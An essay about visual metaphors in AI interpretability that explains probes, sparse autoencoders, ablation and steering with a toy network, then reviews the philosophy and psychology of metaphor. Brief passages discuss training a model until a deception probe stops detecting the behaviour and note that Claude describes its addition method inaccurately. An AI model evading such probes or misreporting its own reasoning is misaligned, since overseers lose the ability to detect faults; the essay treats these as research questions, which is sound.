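# Metaphors of Seeing in AI Interpretability and What They Count as Understanding

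## What interpretability researchers study and the words they use for it

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large store of numbers. Developers choose the network's general design, the data, and a training procedure that gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs, but they don't write the numbers by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a long survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

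A language model is a network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. An engineer at the company that trained one can print out every number in it and still have no idea why it answered one question well and the next one badly.

Interpretability researchers mostly describe their work in terms of sight and space. They call the model a black box, talk about looking inside it, and build tools they call lenses and microscopes. But they are actually working with arithmetic, so this section explains the arithmetic first.

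### A network small enough to work by hand

A staircase lamp with one switch at the top and another at the bottom can be wired to light when exactly one switch is up. A very small network can compute whether the lamp is lit from two inputs, one for each switch, with 1 meaning up and 0 meaning down.

The inputs go to two neurons. A neuron, in this sense, is a short sum: it multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. With the neurons labelled A and B, the whole network is:

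- A = max(0, input 1 + input 2)
- B = max(0, input 1 + input 2 − 1)
- output = A − 2B

| Input 1 | Input 2 | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The weights are the multipliers and constants in the three formulas, such as the −2 in the last one. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the network is in use. The activations are the numbers in columns A and B, which the network recomputes for each input. Together, A and B make up what engineers call a hidden layer. "Hidden" means only that the layer sits between the input and the output; anyone running the program can print its values.

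A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's state, that researchers think some part of the activations represents. B is above zero only when both switches are up, so "both up" is a natural feature to assign to it. A fits a single feature less neatly, since it is 1 when one switch is up and 2 when both are. But the mixture A − 2B is 1 when exactly one switch is up and 0 otherwise, so it indicates "exactly one up" more clearly than A does, even though no single neuron carries it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) mean this sort of mixture when they write in *Zoom In* that features correspond to "directions" in a layer. They also found a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, though researchers dispute how typical such neurons are.

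Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for a property, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge, and for the part of the network that stands for it. In this report, "feature" means the property.

Real networks differ from the lamp mainly in size. In one version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the activations for a single fragment of text form a list of 1,600 numbers, which the model updates at each of its 48 layers.

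### What the tools do to the numbers

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. For the lamp, they would record A and B for many inputs, label each case "both up" or "not both up", and train the classifier, which would learn roughly the rule "yes if B is above one half". When only one switch is up, A is 1 and B is 0 whichever switch it is. The information about which switch is up has been lost by that layer, so a probe for "is switch 1 up?" would do badly on those inputs.

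A probe's success does not prove that the network has learned the property being probed. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) describes an experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which probes identified parts of speech quite accurately from networks with random weights. These networks had learned no grammar, but their activations preserved which words stood nearby, and the probes could learn the rest themselves.

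A researcher using a probe has to know what to look for, which isn't necessary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. For the lamp, the list needs only two entries, the pattern (1, 0), which occurs when one switch is up, and (2, 1), which occurs when both are. Each row of the table then needs one entry or none. The entries have no names, so a person or another AI model has to work out what each one represents from the inputs that activate it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's researchers found over 30 million features this way in one of its Claude models, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

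The lamp network's hidden layer now has two exact descriptions, one in neurons and one in SAE entries, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either. Williams and colleagues think this is normal. In their view, there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them explain, predict and intervene.

Ablation and steering are interventions that alter the numbers while the network runs. Researchers ablate a part by removing it or setting it to zero, then see how the behaviour changes. Holding B at zero leaves three rows of the lamp table unchanged, but with both switches up the output rises from 0 to 2, so B matters only in that case. Similarly, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability researchers suppressed the part of a large model's activations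 tied to words it was poised to use. The model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

Steering means adding a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the activations. One way to find a useful vector is to subtract one set of activations from another. The lamp's activations are (2, 1) with both switches up and (1, 0) with one up, so the difference is (1, 1). Adding (1, 1) while only one switch is up drops the output to 0, as if the other switch were up too. The best-known case in a large model is "Golden Gate Claude", in which Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Amodei, the model then mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

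### The words of sight and space

None of these operations involves seeing anything, except in the sense that a researcher eventually looks at a screen. The vocabulary is another matter.

Researchers call a neural network a "black box" when they can't see how it works. A 2018 workshop on neural networks for language was named BlackboxNLP, and its organisers, Alishahi and colleagues, describe the participants as attempting to "peek inside the neural network black box". Researchers hope to make these systems transparent. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes interpretability as potentially "a unique tool for ensuring that AI is transparent". The article explains that researchers "look inside" a model because they can learn only so much by talking to it, since even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

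Anthropic calls its method for tracing computations "a kind of AI microscope". Olah and colleagues had already compared their work on image networks to the early microscopes that led to cell biology, and OpenAI named its public collection of pictures made from nine vision models "Microscope".

The word "lens" caught on through a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, in which the pseudonymous nostalgebraist offered "a simple (if partial) interpretability lens" for GPT-2. The method takes activations from a middle layer and converts them into words, using the step the model normally applies only after its last layer. For example, after "model with 175", the middle layers gave "million", while the model's final guess was a comma. The correct word was "billion". Amodei uses a medical metaphor, describing the long-run aim as taking a finished model and "essentially do[ing] a 'brain scan'" that would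 detect tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other faults.

Other words describe what the instruments are supposed to find. Olah and colleagues define a circuit as "a computational subgraph of a neural network", meaning some features together with the weights that connect them. In the lamp network, A, B and the two weights leading to the output would form a circuit. The term comes from electronics and suggests space more than sight, since a circuit has a location and one can trace a path through it. The boldest phrase, "read Claude's thoughts", comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), where Anthropic introduced a tool that turns activations into English sentences. Anthropic presented the tool as an answer to the difficulty researchers had in doing this.

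Linguists would call most of these words conceptual metaphors, which are habits of reasoning about one subject using the structure of another. How much a word shapes reasoning depends on who is using it and for what.

In some uses, the metaphor of seeing adds almost nothing to a term's meaning. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines "white-box access" by what an outside auditor may obtain, such as weights, activations and gradients (figures for how much a small change in one number would change a result). A literal white box hides its contents as well as a black one, and probably nobody who reads "grey-box access" pictures a grey box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) builds these colours into access levels numbered AL1 to AL3, and the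 numbers alone would serve as well. The definitions can also change from paper to paper while the colour terms stay the same. Casper and colleagues give activations as an example of white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues list limited access to them under grey-box access.

Researchers can have white-box access to a model without understanding it. Anthropic has complete access to Claude, but writes that the strategies Claude learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us".

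Elsewhere the comparison is a working analogy. Researchers use it to decide what to try and how to interpret results, and they can usually say where it fails. nostalgebraist chose "lens" partly as a caution, because the method shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". The 2026 work on verbalizable representations uses a refined version, the Jacobian lens, which corrects for changes in how information is encoded from layer to layer. Its developers write of "a window into a model's thought processes" but also warn that the lens finds only concepts that fit in a single text fragment. Students encounter this language early. *Week 1*, the opening page of a Northeastern course on interpretability, begins with the question of how "we peer inside a running language model".

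Metaphors written for the public come with fewer warnings. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's tracing tool as "a bit like the fMRI scans" that neuroscientists use to find which brain regions are active in a task, and "a bit" is the only caution in the comparison. Such metaphors also become research targets. Amodei's essay, which addresses governments and rival companies as well as researchers, sets out the vision of an "MRI for AI" and a matching goal for Anthropic, that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

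"Black box" appears in all of these roles, and in politics too. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) says the term is used both to diagnose ignorance and to complain that opacity blocks public scrutiny.

### Five things "understanding a model" can mean

If looking inside is the method, understanding is supposed to be the result, and people mean quite different things by it. At least five are worth keeping apart:

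1. Naming the model's parts, as when a researcher lists its features and circuits and what each represents.
2. Predicting its behaviour on new inputs.
3. Changing its behaviour on purpose. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answers "Austin". Anthropic's researchers replaced the activations for Texas with those for California, and it answered "Sacramento".
4. Explaining why it came to be so. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English questions in other languages, and researchers found the training data that caused this.
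5. Knowing when to rely on it, and for which tasks.

Researchers differ over which of these counts as understanding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals, such as controlling it. A complete list of the network's parts would not meet that definition if nobody could use it. Amodei raises the same worry about Anthropic's own results in an essay, where he supposes that researchers know every concept and circuit in a model and asks, "So what?"

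A simple sum shows that someone can have some of the five without the others. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude answers 95. Anyone who can add and knows that Claude is good at small sums could have predicted this without knowing anything about its parts. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation and found two parallel paths, one that roughly estimates the total and another that works out the last digit exactly. This was a real discovery about the parts, but it barely improves the prediction. It also doesn't explain why training produced this arrangement instead of the method schools teach, or show how to switch the model to that method. Checking a thousand of Claude's twelve-digit sums against a calculator would probably be a better way to decide whether to trust it with them than studying the two paths.

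When asked how it got 95, Claude describes adding the digits and carrying the 1, which is not how it adds. A person who believed this description would still predict Claude's answers correctly.

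## How treating understanding as seeing carries assumptions into research

English speakers say "I see" to mean "I understand." Interpretability researchers extend this metaphor to neural networks when they speak of lenses and black boxes. In *Metaphors we live by* (2003, first published in 1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that metaphor is part of thought as well as language, and that ordinary phrases are evidence of how people reason.

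### How a metaphor carries an inference

Their first example is argument. English speakers attack a position, defend a claim, and win or lose a debate. War is the source, the subject whose structure people use to understand the target, argument. The mapping pairs parts of the two subjects, such as the other speaker with the enemy and a claim with ground to hold. An entailment is an inference that holds in the source and that people apply to the target. For instance, money is a limited resource, and limited resources are valuable. People who think of time as money treat time as limited and valuable, so they budget it and complain when someone wastes it.

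A metaphor never carries over every feature of its source. People say that a theory has foundations and may collapse, but they rarely ask about its staircases. They also talk about spending time as if it were money, but they can't get a badly spent afternoon back or keep time in a bank.

A metaphor also draws attention to some parts of its subject and away from others, which Lakoff and Johnson call highlighting and hiding. People who think of an argument as a battle to be won can forget that they are also giving each other time in the hope of understanding one another. In a subtler example, which Lakoff and Johnson take from Michael Reddy, people talk about language as if speakers put ideas into words and send them to a listener, who takes them out again. This metaphor implies that the meaning is in the words.

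Pamela Downing recorded the sentence "Please sit in the apple juice seat" in a real conversation. An overnight guest had come down to breakfast and found four places laid, three with orange juice and one with apple juice. The guest knew where to sit, but nobody could have worked that out from the sentence alone. Interpretability researchers use the same structure when they say that a layer "contains" information about grammar.

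In *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, Lakoff and Johnson (1980) write that "each metaphor hides more than it highlights", and that people need several inconsistent metaphors to think about anything abstract. They also describe metaphors that treat something as a thing when it isn't inherently one, which lets people count it. Amodei's figure of more than 30 million features in one Claude model depends on such a step, because someone first had to decide how many features the sparse autoencoder would learn.

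### What seeing lends to understanding

Lakoff and Johnson include "understanding is seeing" in their collection of metaphors. They list phrases that belong to it but don't work through the inferences. The right-hand column below is an attempt to do so. Some of this has to be reconstruction, because every metaphor leaves something implicit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on metaphor.

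| In seeing | In understanding | Inference people can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| A viewer faces an object | A person considers an idea ("I view it differently") | The object was there before the viewer arrived |
| Light falls on the object | Someone explains the idea ("Could you elucidate?") | Light shows the object and doesn't alter it |
| Fog blocks the view | The matter is obscure ("a murky discussion") | Clearing the fog is enough |
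| Glass lets the light through | The argument is clear ("a transparent argument") | Good glass contributes nothing of its own |
| Two viewers stand in different places | Two people disagree ("my point of view") | Both are looking at the same thing |
| The viewer recognises the object | The person gets the point ("the whole picture") | Recognition is immediate and needs no proof |

All six inferences are reasonable when the object is a cup on a table. They are easy to miss until one compares seeing with another metaphor for understanding. People also talk about grasping ideas, and grasping a cup, unlike seeing it, moves it.

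Porwol and Scharlau (2025), in *What do metaphors of understanding hide?*, turned this sort of comparison into a method. Any metaphor leaves out infinitely many things, so they count an aspect as hidden only if it is central to what the metaphor describes and clashes with the metaphor, or if other metaphors for the same thing clearly emphasise it. They asked native English speakers to explain with a metaphor what understanding is like, and collected 298 texts. They then sorted the metaphorical words with FrameNet, a database that groups words by the kind of situation they describe, and scored each group on 13 aspects of understanding.

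Words such as "see" and "hear" present understanding as a sudden and completed change. In these metaphors, the perceiver "neither controls nor alters" what is perceived, doesn't act on purpose, and doesn't need other people. "Look" and "observe" present understanding as deliberate and as neither sudden nor complete, but the observer still controls nothing. Across all the metaphors, the aspect of understanding most often missing was that people usually reach it with someone else's help.

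Words for perceiving appeared in only 52 of the texts, however, compared with 78 for words of making and 129 for "have" and "possess". The last figure is probably high in large part because "have an understanding" is a stock phrase, and Porwol and Scharlau caution that they did not measure how often people use each metaphor in ordinary speech. Even so, English speakers have many ways to talk about understanding besides seeing. Interpretability researchers use some of these too, as when they "reverse-engineer" a network, but they name their tools after eyes and optics.

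### Metaphors that theories and policies depend on

Boyd (1979), in *Metaphor and theory change*, argues that sometimes nobody can replace a metaphor with a literal statement. This answers a scientist who might say that none of this matters because a careful writer can always make that replacement. Boyd starts from the philosopher Max Black's attack on the "substitution view" that every metaphorical statement has a literal equivalent, even if a clumsier one.

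Some scientific metaphors fit the substitution view. A teacher who compares the atom to a tiny solar system could drop the comparison and state the physics. But Boyd thinks that other metaphors, which he calls theory-constitutive, are part of the theory itself, because scientists don't yet know a literal way to say the same thing. His main examples came from the psychology of the time, which described thinking as information processing and memory as a store. Psychologists couldn't say exactly in which respects a brain resembles a computer. Boyd didn't see this as a defect, because it gave them something to investigate. He thought that as they found out more, their terms could come to fit the real causes of behaviour.

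By this standard, "circuit" is an ordinary technical term, since Olah and colleagues can define it as some features and the weights between them, without mentioning electronics. "Feature" is a better candidate for a theory-constitutive metaphor. Researchers explain it by saying that part of the activations represents a property, but they still disagree about what "represents" means.

Such a term may refer to nothing. Chemists once explained burning by the release of phlogiston, a substance that did not exist. On one well-known theory, a word refers to whatever caused people to introduce it. That theory can't easily explain why "phlogiston" referred to nothing, since something real caused chemists to introduce the word. Cummiskey (2010), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, draws on Boyd for a hybrid theory in which a word's reference depends on a description as well as on causes.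 A metaphor can supply part of that description and so limit what the word could refer to. If that is right, the way researchers picture features affects what "feature" can refer to. If they picture separate, stable objects that are already there to be found, and networks turn out to have nothing that separate or stable, they would have to either change the picture or conclude that there are no features.

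Metaphors can also shape how people define a problem before there is any theory. In *Generative metaphor*, a chapter first published in 1979, Schön (1993) uses the title phrase for the process of carrying a way of looking at things from one area of experience to another.

The technical case in the chapter concerns a group of product developers whose synthetic-bristle paintbrush put paint on in blobs. They copied details of natural bristles, such as the split ends, but this didn't help. Then one of them remarked that a paintbrush is a kind of pump. The group turned their attention from the bristles to the spaces between them, through which paint flows when a painter presses the brush against a wall. They noticed that natural bristles bend in a gentle curve, while the synthetic ones bent at more of an angle, and guessed that the angle was disturbing the flow. They tried several ways of making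 the synthetic bristles curve, and some worked. The developers had sensed a likeness between brushes and pumps before they could say what it consisted of.

In the policy case, Schön contrasts two stories about poor urban housing. In one, the neighbourhood has a disease, blight, which the city must cure. In the other, it is a natural community that the city's plans threaten to break up. Planners who accept the disease story clear the area and rebuild, while those who accept the community story look for ways to support the people already there. Each story makes its remedy seem obvious. *Generative metaphor and policy-making*, an encyclopedia entry from the Union of International Associations, reports that Schön also thought facts can't resolve such conflicts, because each side has already used its metaphor to select the relevant facts.

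That seems too strong. The two sides could agree beforehand to count how many displaced families ended up in better homes, and the result would count against one of them. But a milder claim, that the way a problem is described can suggest a solution, fits interpretability well. If a model is described as a closed box, the obvious step is to build an instrument for looking inside. A regulator who thought of the same model as an untested drug would start with trials, and might not care much about what is inside.

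### The case against sight as a model of knowledge

Philosophers criticized visual theories of knowledge long before language models existed. John Dewey gave these theories their usual name, the "spectator theory of knowledge", in *The Quest for Certainty* (1929). Dewey thought that philosophers had modelled knowing on what they supposed happens in vision. Light travels from the object to the eye, which makes a difference to the viewer but "none to the thing seen", so knowing means registering something that was already fixed. Dewey argued that experimental science doesn't work like this. Chemists learn what a substance is by heating it, dissolving it and combining it with other things, and what they know is how it responds. By this standard, the serious methods in interpretability are ablation and steering, which intervene on the model, and reading its activations is only a starting point.

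Richard Rorty's *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979) criticizes a related picture, in which the mind is a "great mirror" that holds more or less accurate representations of the world. Rorty argued that nobody can step outside their representations to compare them with the world, so he treated justification as a social practice in which people give each other reasons.

Unusually, interpretability researchers can check a proposed mechanism against the network itself, because they have every number in it. But to label a pattern "deception", they also need a view about what counts as deception, which they can't get by comparing numbers. For that they depend on the reasons people give one another.

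In "The Mind's Eye" (1983), Evelyn Fox Keller and Christine Grontkowski point out that for Plato, the eye took an active part in seeing by sending out its own light, which joined with the light outside, so that vision was a kind of contact. Later optics treated the eye as a passive receiver, and Descartes assigned the active part to a mind distinct from the body. Keller and Grontkowski argue that the ideal of knowledge as seeing always combined distance from the object with a feeling of connection to it, but that modern scientists came to emphasise the distance.

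Donna Haraway's "Situated Knowledges" (1988) is the critique most useful in practice. Haraway rejects the "god trick" of seeing everything from nowhere. She keeps the language of vision but asks viewers to say where they are looking from and what they are looking with, and to answer for what they report. In interpretability, this would mean that researchers who say what a model "represents" would also have to state the inputs, the layer, the tool they used, and the data that tool was trained on.

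Bratich (2016) argues in *Occult(ing) Transparency* that cameras, algorithms and recording devices select and enhance parts of the world so that someone can act on the resulting picture. In Bratich's account, people who demand transparency instead imagine a window that has become dirty, and so presume that nothing else stands between them and the world.

In *Seeing Through Transparency*, Doolan recalls coming home from the library as a student and thinking that somebody had cleaned all the buildings across the road, when in fact a neighbour had washed Doolan's windows. Doolan concludes that perfectly clear glass is itself hidden. A researcher who switches to a better sparse autoencoder and gets a tidier list of features could make the same mistake by concluding that the model is tidy.

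### Active vision, dead metaphors and other objections

One reply to these critics is that they are unfair to vision. Haraway made the point too, describing eyes as "active perceptual systems" that build in their own ways of seeing. A 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein supports this. They gave pairs of kittens reared in the dark their first experience of light on a sort of carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to guide their paws by sight and to avoid a drop, but the carried kittens did not. Ian Hacking similarly argued that people learn to see through a microscope by doing things with it.

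The research on active vision is good psychology, but it doesn't solve the problem. Lakoff and Johnson hold that metaphors rest on people's experience, and people ordinarily experience seeing as opening their eyes and finding the room there. Someone who uses seeing as a metaphor will probably have that experience in mind. The research does suggest a better metaphor, in which a researcher has to learn to see a network by intervening in it.

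Another reply is that these are dead metaphors. A researcher who writes "we see that accuracy falls" is probably not thinking of eyes. Lakoff and Johnson reserve the word "dead" for isolated phrases such as "the foot of the mountain", and say that a phrase belonging to a system of phrases is alive even if it's in every dictionary. But belonging to a system doesn't by itself show that a phrase is alive, since the whole system could be left over from a way of thinking that people have given up. In "The Career of Metaphor" (2005), the psychologists Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner proposed that people understand a new metaphor by comparing its two subjects, but that a familiar one can acquire its own abstract meaning, which people then use directly. "See", in the sense of "understand", may well have acquired such a meaning.

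Schön, by contrast, thought that a metaphor influences people more once they stop noticing it, because they never ask whether it fits. *Metaphors for AI*, Making Science Public's survey of recent research, reports a similar view from Murray-Rust, Nicenboim and Lockton, who say that terms such as "black box", "training" and "bias" have unnoticed associations that can mislead designers of AI systems.

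According to Lakoff and Johnson, one sign that a metaphor is still alive is that people extend it to parts of the source they hadn't used before. People don't extend "white-box access" to other features of a box, such as its paint. There is some evidence that they extend "lens", since researchers who had one went on to discuss what it leaves out and to build a corrected version. This evidence is weak, though, because they may have found the correction by doing the mathematics and chosen the name afterwards.

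Gregory Murphy argued in "On Metaphoric Representation" (1996) that the evidence for Lakoff and Johnson's theory of metaphor is circular. They infer from phrases that people think of argument as war, then use that way of thinking to explain the phrases. They acknowledge that they rely mainly on linguistic evidence. Avoiding the circularity requires another kind of evidence, such as experiments that change the metaphor and measure people's judgements.

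It can also be hard to tell which source a metaphor draws on. David Ritchie (2003) pointed out that "attack", "defend" and "strategy" suit chess as well as war. Sight words raise the same difficulty, as with "black box", which has as much to do with containers as with sight.

Conceptual metaphor theory is hard to refute because it holds that metaphors map only partially. If people fail to draw some inference from a metaphor, a defender can always say that the inference belongs to the unused part, as staircases do when theories are described as buildings. So we can't tell from a list of phrases which inferences a given researcher relies on. For example, nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" partly as a caution.

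### Five assumptions that experiments could refute

Because of these objections, it would be a mistake to read beliefs off researchers' vocabulary. It's safer to ask whether the inferences would be true of neural networks if someone did draw them. Five seem important enough to test:

1. The thing is already there.
2. Looking leaves it unchanged.
3. Concealment is the obstacle.
4. People recognise what they see without further test.
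5. The explanation lies inside.

The list is this reference's own analysis. None of the writers above proposes it, and another analyst might divide the matter differently.

A cup is on the table whether or not anyone looks. The corresponding claim about features is that they belong to the network and not to the tool, so training the same tool twice should find the same ones. The lamp network from the previous section shows how this could fail. The sparse autoencoder there had two entries, (1, 0) for "exactly one up" and (2, 1) for "both up". But a list of (1, 0) and (1, 1) reproduces the same activations, since (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). In that list, (1, 0) is used whenever *at least* one switch is up.

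An autoencoder designed to use as few entries as possible at a time will yield the feature "exactly one up" rather than "at least one up", but its designers chose that preference. For a large model, researchers could train several autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points. If the resulting lists of features reproduced the activations equally well but didn't match, even allowing for some lists dividing things more finely than others, that would count against the claim that the network has one particular set of features. Researchers could also apply the tool to a network with random weights. If the features looked just as convincing there, how convincing they look would not be evidence that training had produced them.

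The assumption that looking changes nothing is truer of neural networks than of almost anything else scientists study. Copying activations to a file has no effect on the model, and an engineer can rerun the same input a thousand times, so the engineer is close to being the spectator Dewey described. The assumption causes problems when people intervene on the network or act on what they have found. For example, holding B at zero with both switches up makes the lamp network output 2, which it never does in normal use, so we are partly studying a damaged network.

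A more worrying case is a developer who trains a model until a probe for deception no longer detects any. The claim in question is that a measurement keeps its relation to behaviour once people start using it as a target. To test it, researchers would train a model against a probe that reliably detects some unwanted behaviour, then measure the behaviour by other means. If the behaviour continues but the probe no longer detects it, the claim is false for that probe.

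If concealment were the main obstacle to understanding a model, then access to its internals should bring understanding. An experiment could test this by giving one group of researchers a model's inputs and outputs, and another group the weights and activations as well. Both would have the same amount of time to predict how the model will behave on new inputs, or to find a fault that someone has planted in it. Similar scores would count against the claim. There is already some reason to doubt it, because Anthropic has complete access to Claude and still describes its strategies as inscrutable. In the lamp network, too, every number was visible from the start, and the useful step was to combine two columns of the table into A − 2B.

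Porwol and Scharlau found that words for seeing suggest suddenness, an assumption that could mislead researchers most when they recognize what a feature represents. If the twenty passages that activate a feature most strongly are all about bridges, a researcher may feel that the matter is settled. Researchers could test whether descriptions that seem obvious also make good predictions. They could write the description down first, then use it to predict where in new text the feature will be active, including where it is only weakly active, and what will happen if they steer with it. They would also need a control in which people describe randomly chosen patterns without knowing which ones are random. If people are as confident about those as about the real features, their confidence is very weak evidence that their descriptions are right.

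The idea that the explanation lies inside comes from combining the metaphor of sight with that of a container, which Lakoff and Johnson trace to people's experience of their own bodies as having an inside and an outside. Sight alone doesn't imply an inside, since people can look at a landscape as easily as into a box. In its weak form, the idea must be true, because a network computes all its outputs from its weights and its input. The more interesting claim is that studying the inside gives the most useful answer to a question about behaviour.

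Seeing inside a model plainly doesn't answer some questions about its behaviour, as when Anthropic's researchers traced Claude Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language to its training data. To find out how common such questions are, researchers could keep a model's weights fixed and vary its surroundings, such as its instructions, the documents it receives and the other programs it works with. One team would predict the model's behaviour from a description of the surroundings, and another from what it had learned about the model's features and circuits. If the first team did better on most questions, the claim that understanding a model means seeing inside it would fail for those questions. Similarly, someone asked to take the "apple juice seat" at breakfast would learn more from how the table was laid than from studying the words.

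## Whether metaphors change people's judgements: the experiments

Psychologists test whether a metaphor affects people's judgements by giving two groups the same facts with different metaphors and comparing their decisions. If the decisions differ, they call the difference a framing effect. Most of the experiments are about politics and a few are about AI. The participants were students and members of the public, so applying the results to interpretability researchers takes some guesswork.

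### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

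The psychologists had already asked 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. These people wanted to hunt the beast down and cage or kill it. For the virus, they wanted to find the source and teach residents how to avoid infection. The psychologists predicted that if readers carried these inferences over to crime, the beast metaphor would make them favour police and prisons, and the virus metaphor would make them favour schools and jobs. The results matched this prediction. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four more experiments online.

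| What readers did | Chose enforcement (beast) | Chose enforcement (virus) | Answers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed a solution, after several metaphorical phrases | 74% | 56% | 455 |
| Proposed a solution, after one metaphorical word | 71% | 54% | 246 |
| Gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus", then read a report containing neither word | 64% | 65% | 220 |
| Chose a topic to investigate, with the metaphor in the first sentence | 40% | 22% | 178 |
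| Chose a topic to investigate, with the metaphor in the last sentence | 31% | 36% | 172 |

The synonym experiment suggests that people have to read that crime *is* a beast, not just think about beasts. The last experiment suggests that the metaphor has to come early. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think that readers use it to interpret whatever follows. For example, the report mentions the city's weakened "defense systems", which could mean different things to someone thinking of a predator and someone thinking of an infection.

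The fourth experiment most resembles a research decision, because readers could investigate one of four things (schools, the economy, the police or the prisons) before recommending anything. If a metaphor affects what people investigate, they may never find the evidence that would have changed their minds. But this is one result from 178 people, and a rough calculation from the counts puts the true difference anywhere between about 4 and 31 percentage points.

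In the first experiment, only 3% of readers identified the metaphor as an important influence. Most pointed to the crime statistics, which were identical in both versions. In a 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the same psychologists found an effect even among people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read. So asking researchers whether the word "microscope" affects their choice of experiments wouldn't tell us much about whether it does.

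### A version without the metaphor

Comparing responses to the beast and virus versions doesn't show which metaphor changed people's minds, or whether both did. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) therefore added a third version, "Crime is a problem". They also noticed that the rest of the report was full of metaphors that could support either image, such as a city that was "in good shape" before it "succumbed", so they wrote versions without these. Participants ranked five policies. The first experiment was in Dutch, about the real city of Almere, and the other three were in English, about Addison. The four experiments had 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants, respectively.

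None of the four experiments showed a framing effect. In the fourth and largest, 53% of people who read that crime was a beast put an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% of those who read that it was a virus and 56% of those who read that it was a problem. The first three experiments were probably too small to detect a small effect, so the fourth is the best evidence.

Reading about crime did change people's preferences. In the first two experiments, Steen and colleagues asked for those preferences before and after people read the report. On a scale from 0 to 2, support for enforcement rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. The choice of metaphor made no detectable difference to the rise.

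Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that Steen and colleagues had misclassified one of the five policies, which was to set up neighbourhood watch programmes and do more community outreach. Everyone had been counting this policy as enforcement. In an earlier survey, 35 people had given it an average of 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but 242 people gave it an average of 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it as reform and then found a gap of about 5 points in the expected direction, both in their own new experiment and in the part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment that used the original report.

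The new classification is reasonable, but the result depends on it. Under the old one, the combined data showed a statistically significant effect in the wrong direction, with virus readers more in favour of enforcement. It's hard to have much confidence in an effect that reverses when one ambiguous policy is reclassified.

Their other new experiment avoids the problem because it offered only two policies, more street patrols or better schools and after-school programmes. It had 521 participants, and 61% of the beast readers chose patrols, compared with 53% of the virus readers. The effect is probably real, though the evidence only just meets the usual standard for statistical significance. It is also much smaller than in 2011, when the metaphor made a bigger difference than whether someone was a Republican or a Democrat. In this experiment, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols,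 a gap almost three times as large as the one between beast and virus readers.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also questioned whether a neutral version is possible. When they asked 248 people how severe each phrase made crime seem, "problem" scored 58 out of 100, while "beast" and "virus" scored about 79. People might therefore respond differently to "problem" because it sounds milder, whether or not it is a metaphor. This is a good argument against relying on "problem" as a neutral baseline, but it doesn't explain why Steen and colleagues found no difference between "beast" and "virus", since comparing those two doesn't require a baseline.

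### Metaphorical words and metaphorical ideas

Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 experiments on political topics, with 34,783 participants in all. They required each experiment to include a version without the metaphor, so they left out the 2011 study.

On average, the metaphor moved people's views in the direction it suggested by 0.11 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). This is a small effect. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the metaphor would lean further in its direction about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

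The average covers two kinds of experiment. In 55 experiments, researchers changed some of the words, for example by describing the euro crisis with "under fire" and "casualties". The effect was 0.04, close to zero. In the other 36, the metaphor was in the way the whole text treated its subject. For example, a news story about an election can treat politics as a war by focusing on the candidates' tactics, without using any military words. Here the effect was 0.22, or about 56% in the comparison of two random people.

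If these figures carried over to interpretability, renaming a tool would barely change what people think of it. An article written around the idea that the truth about a model is hidden inside it might have a larger effect.

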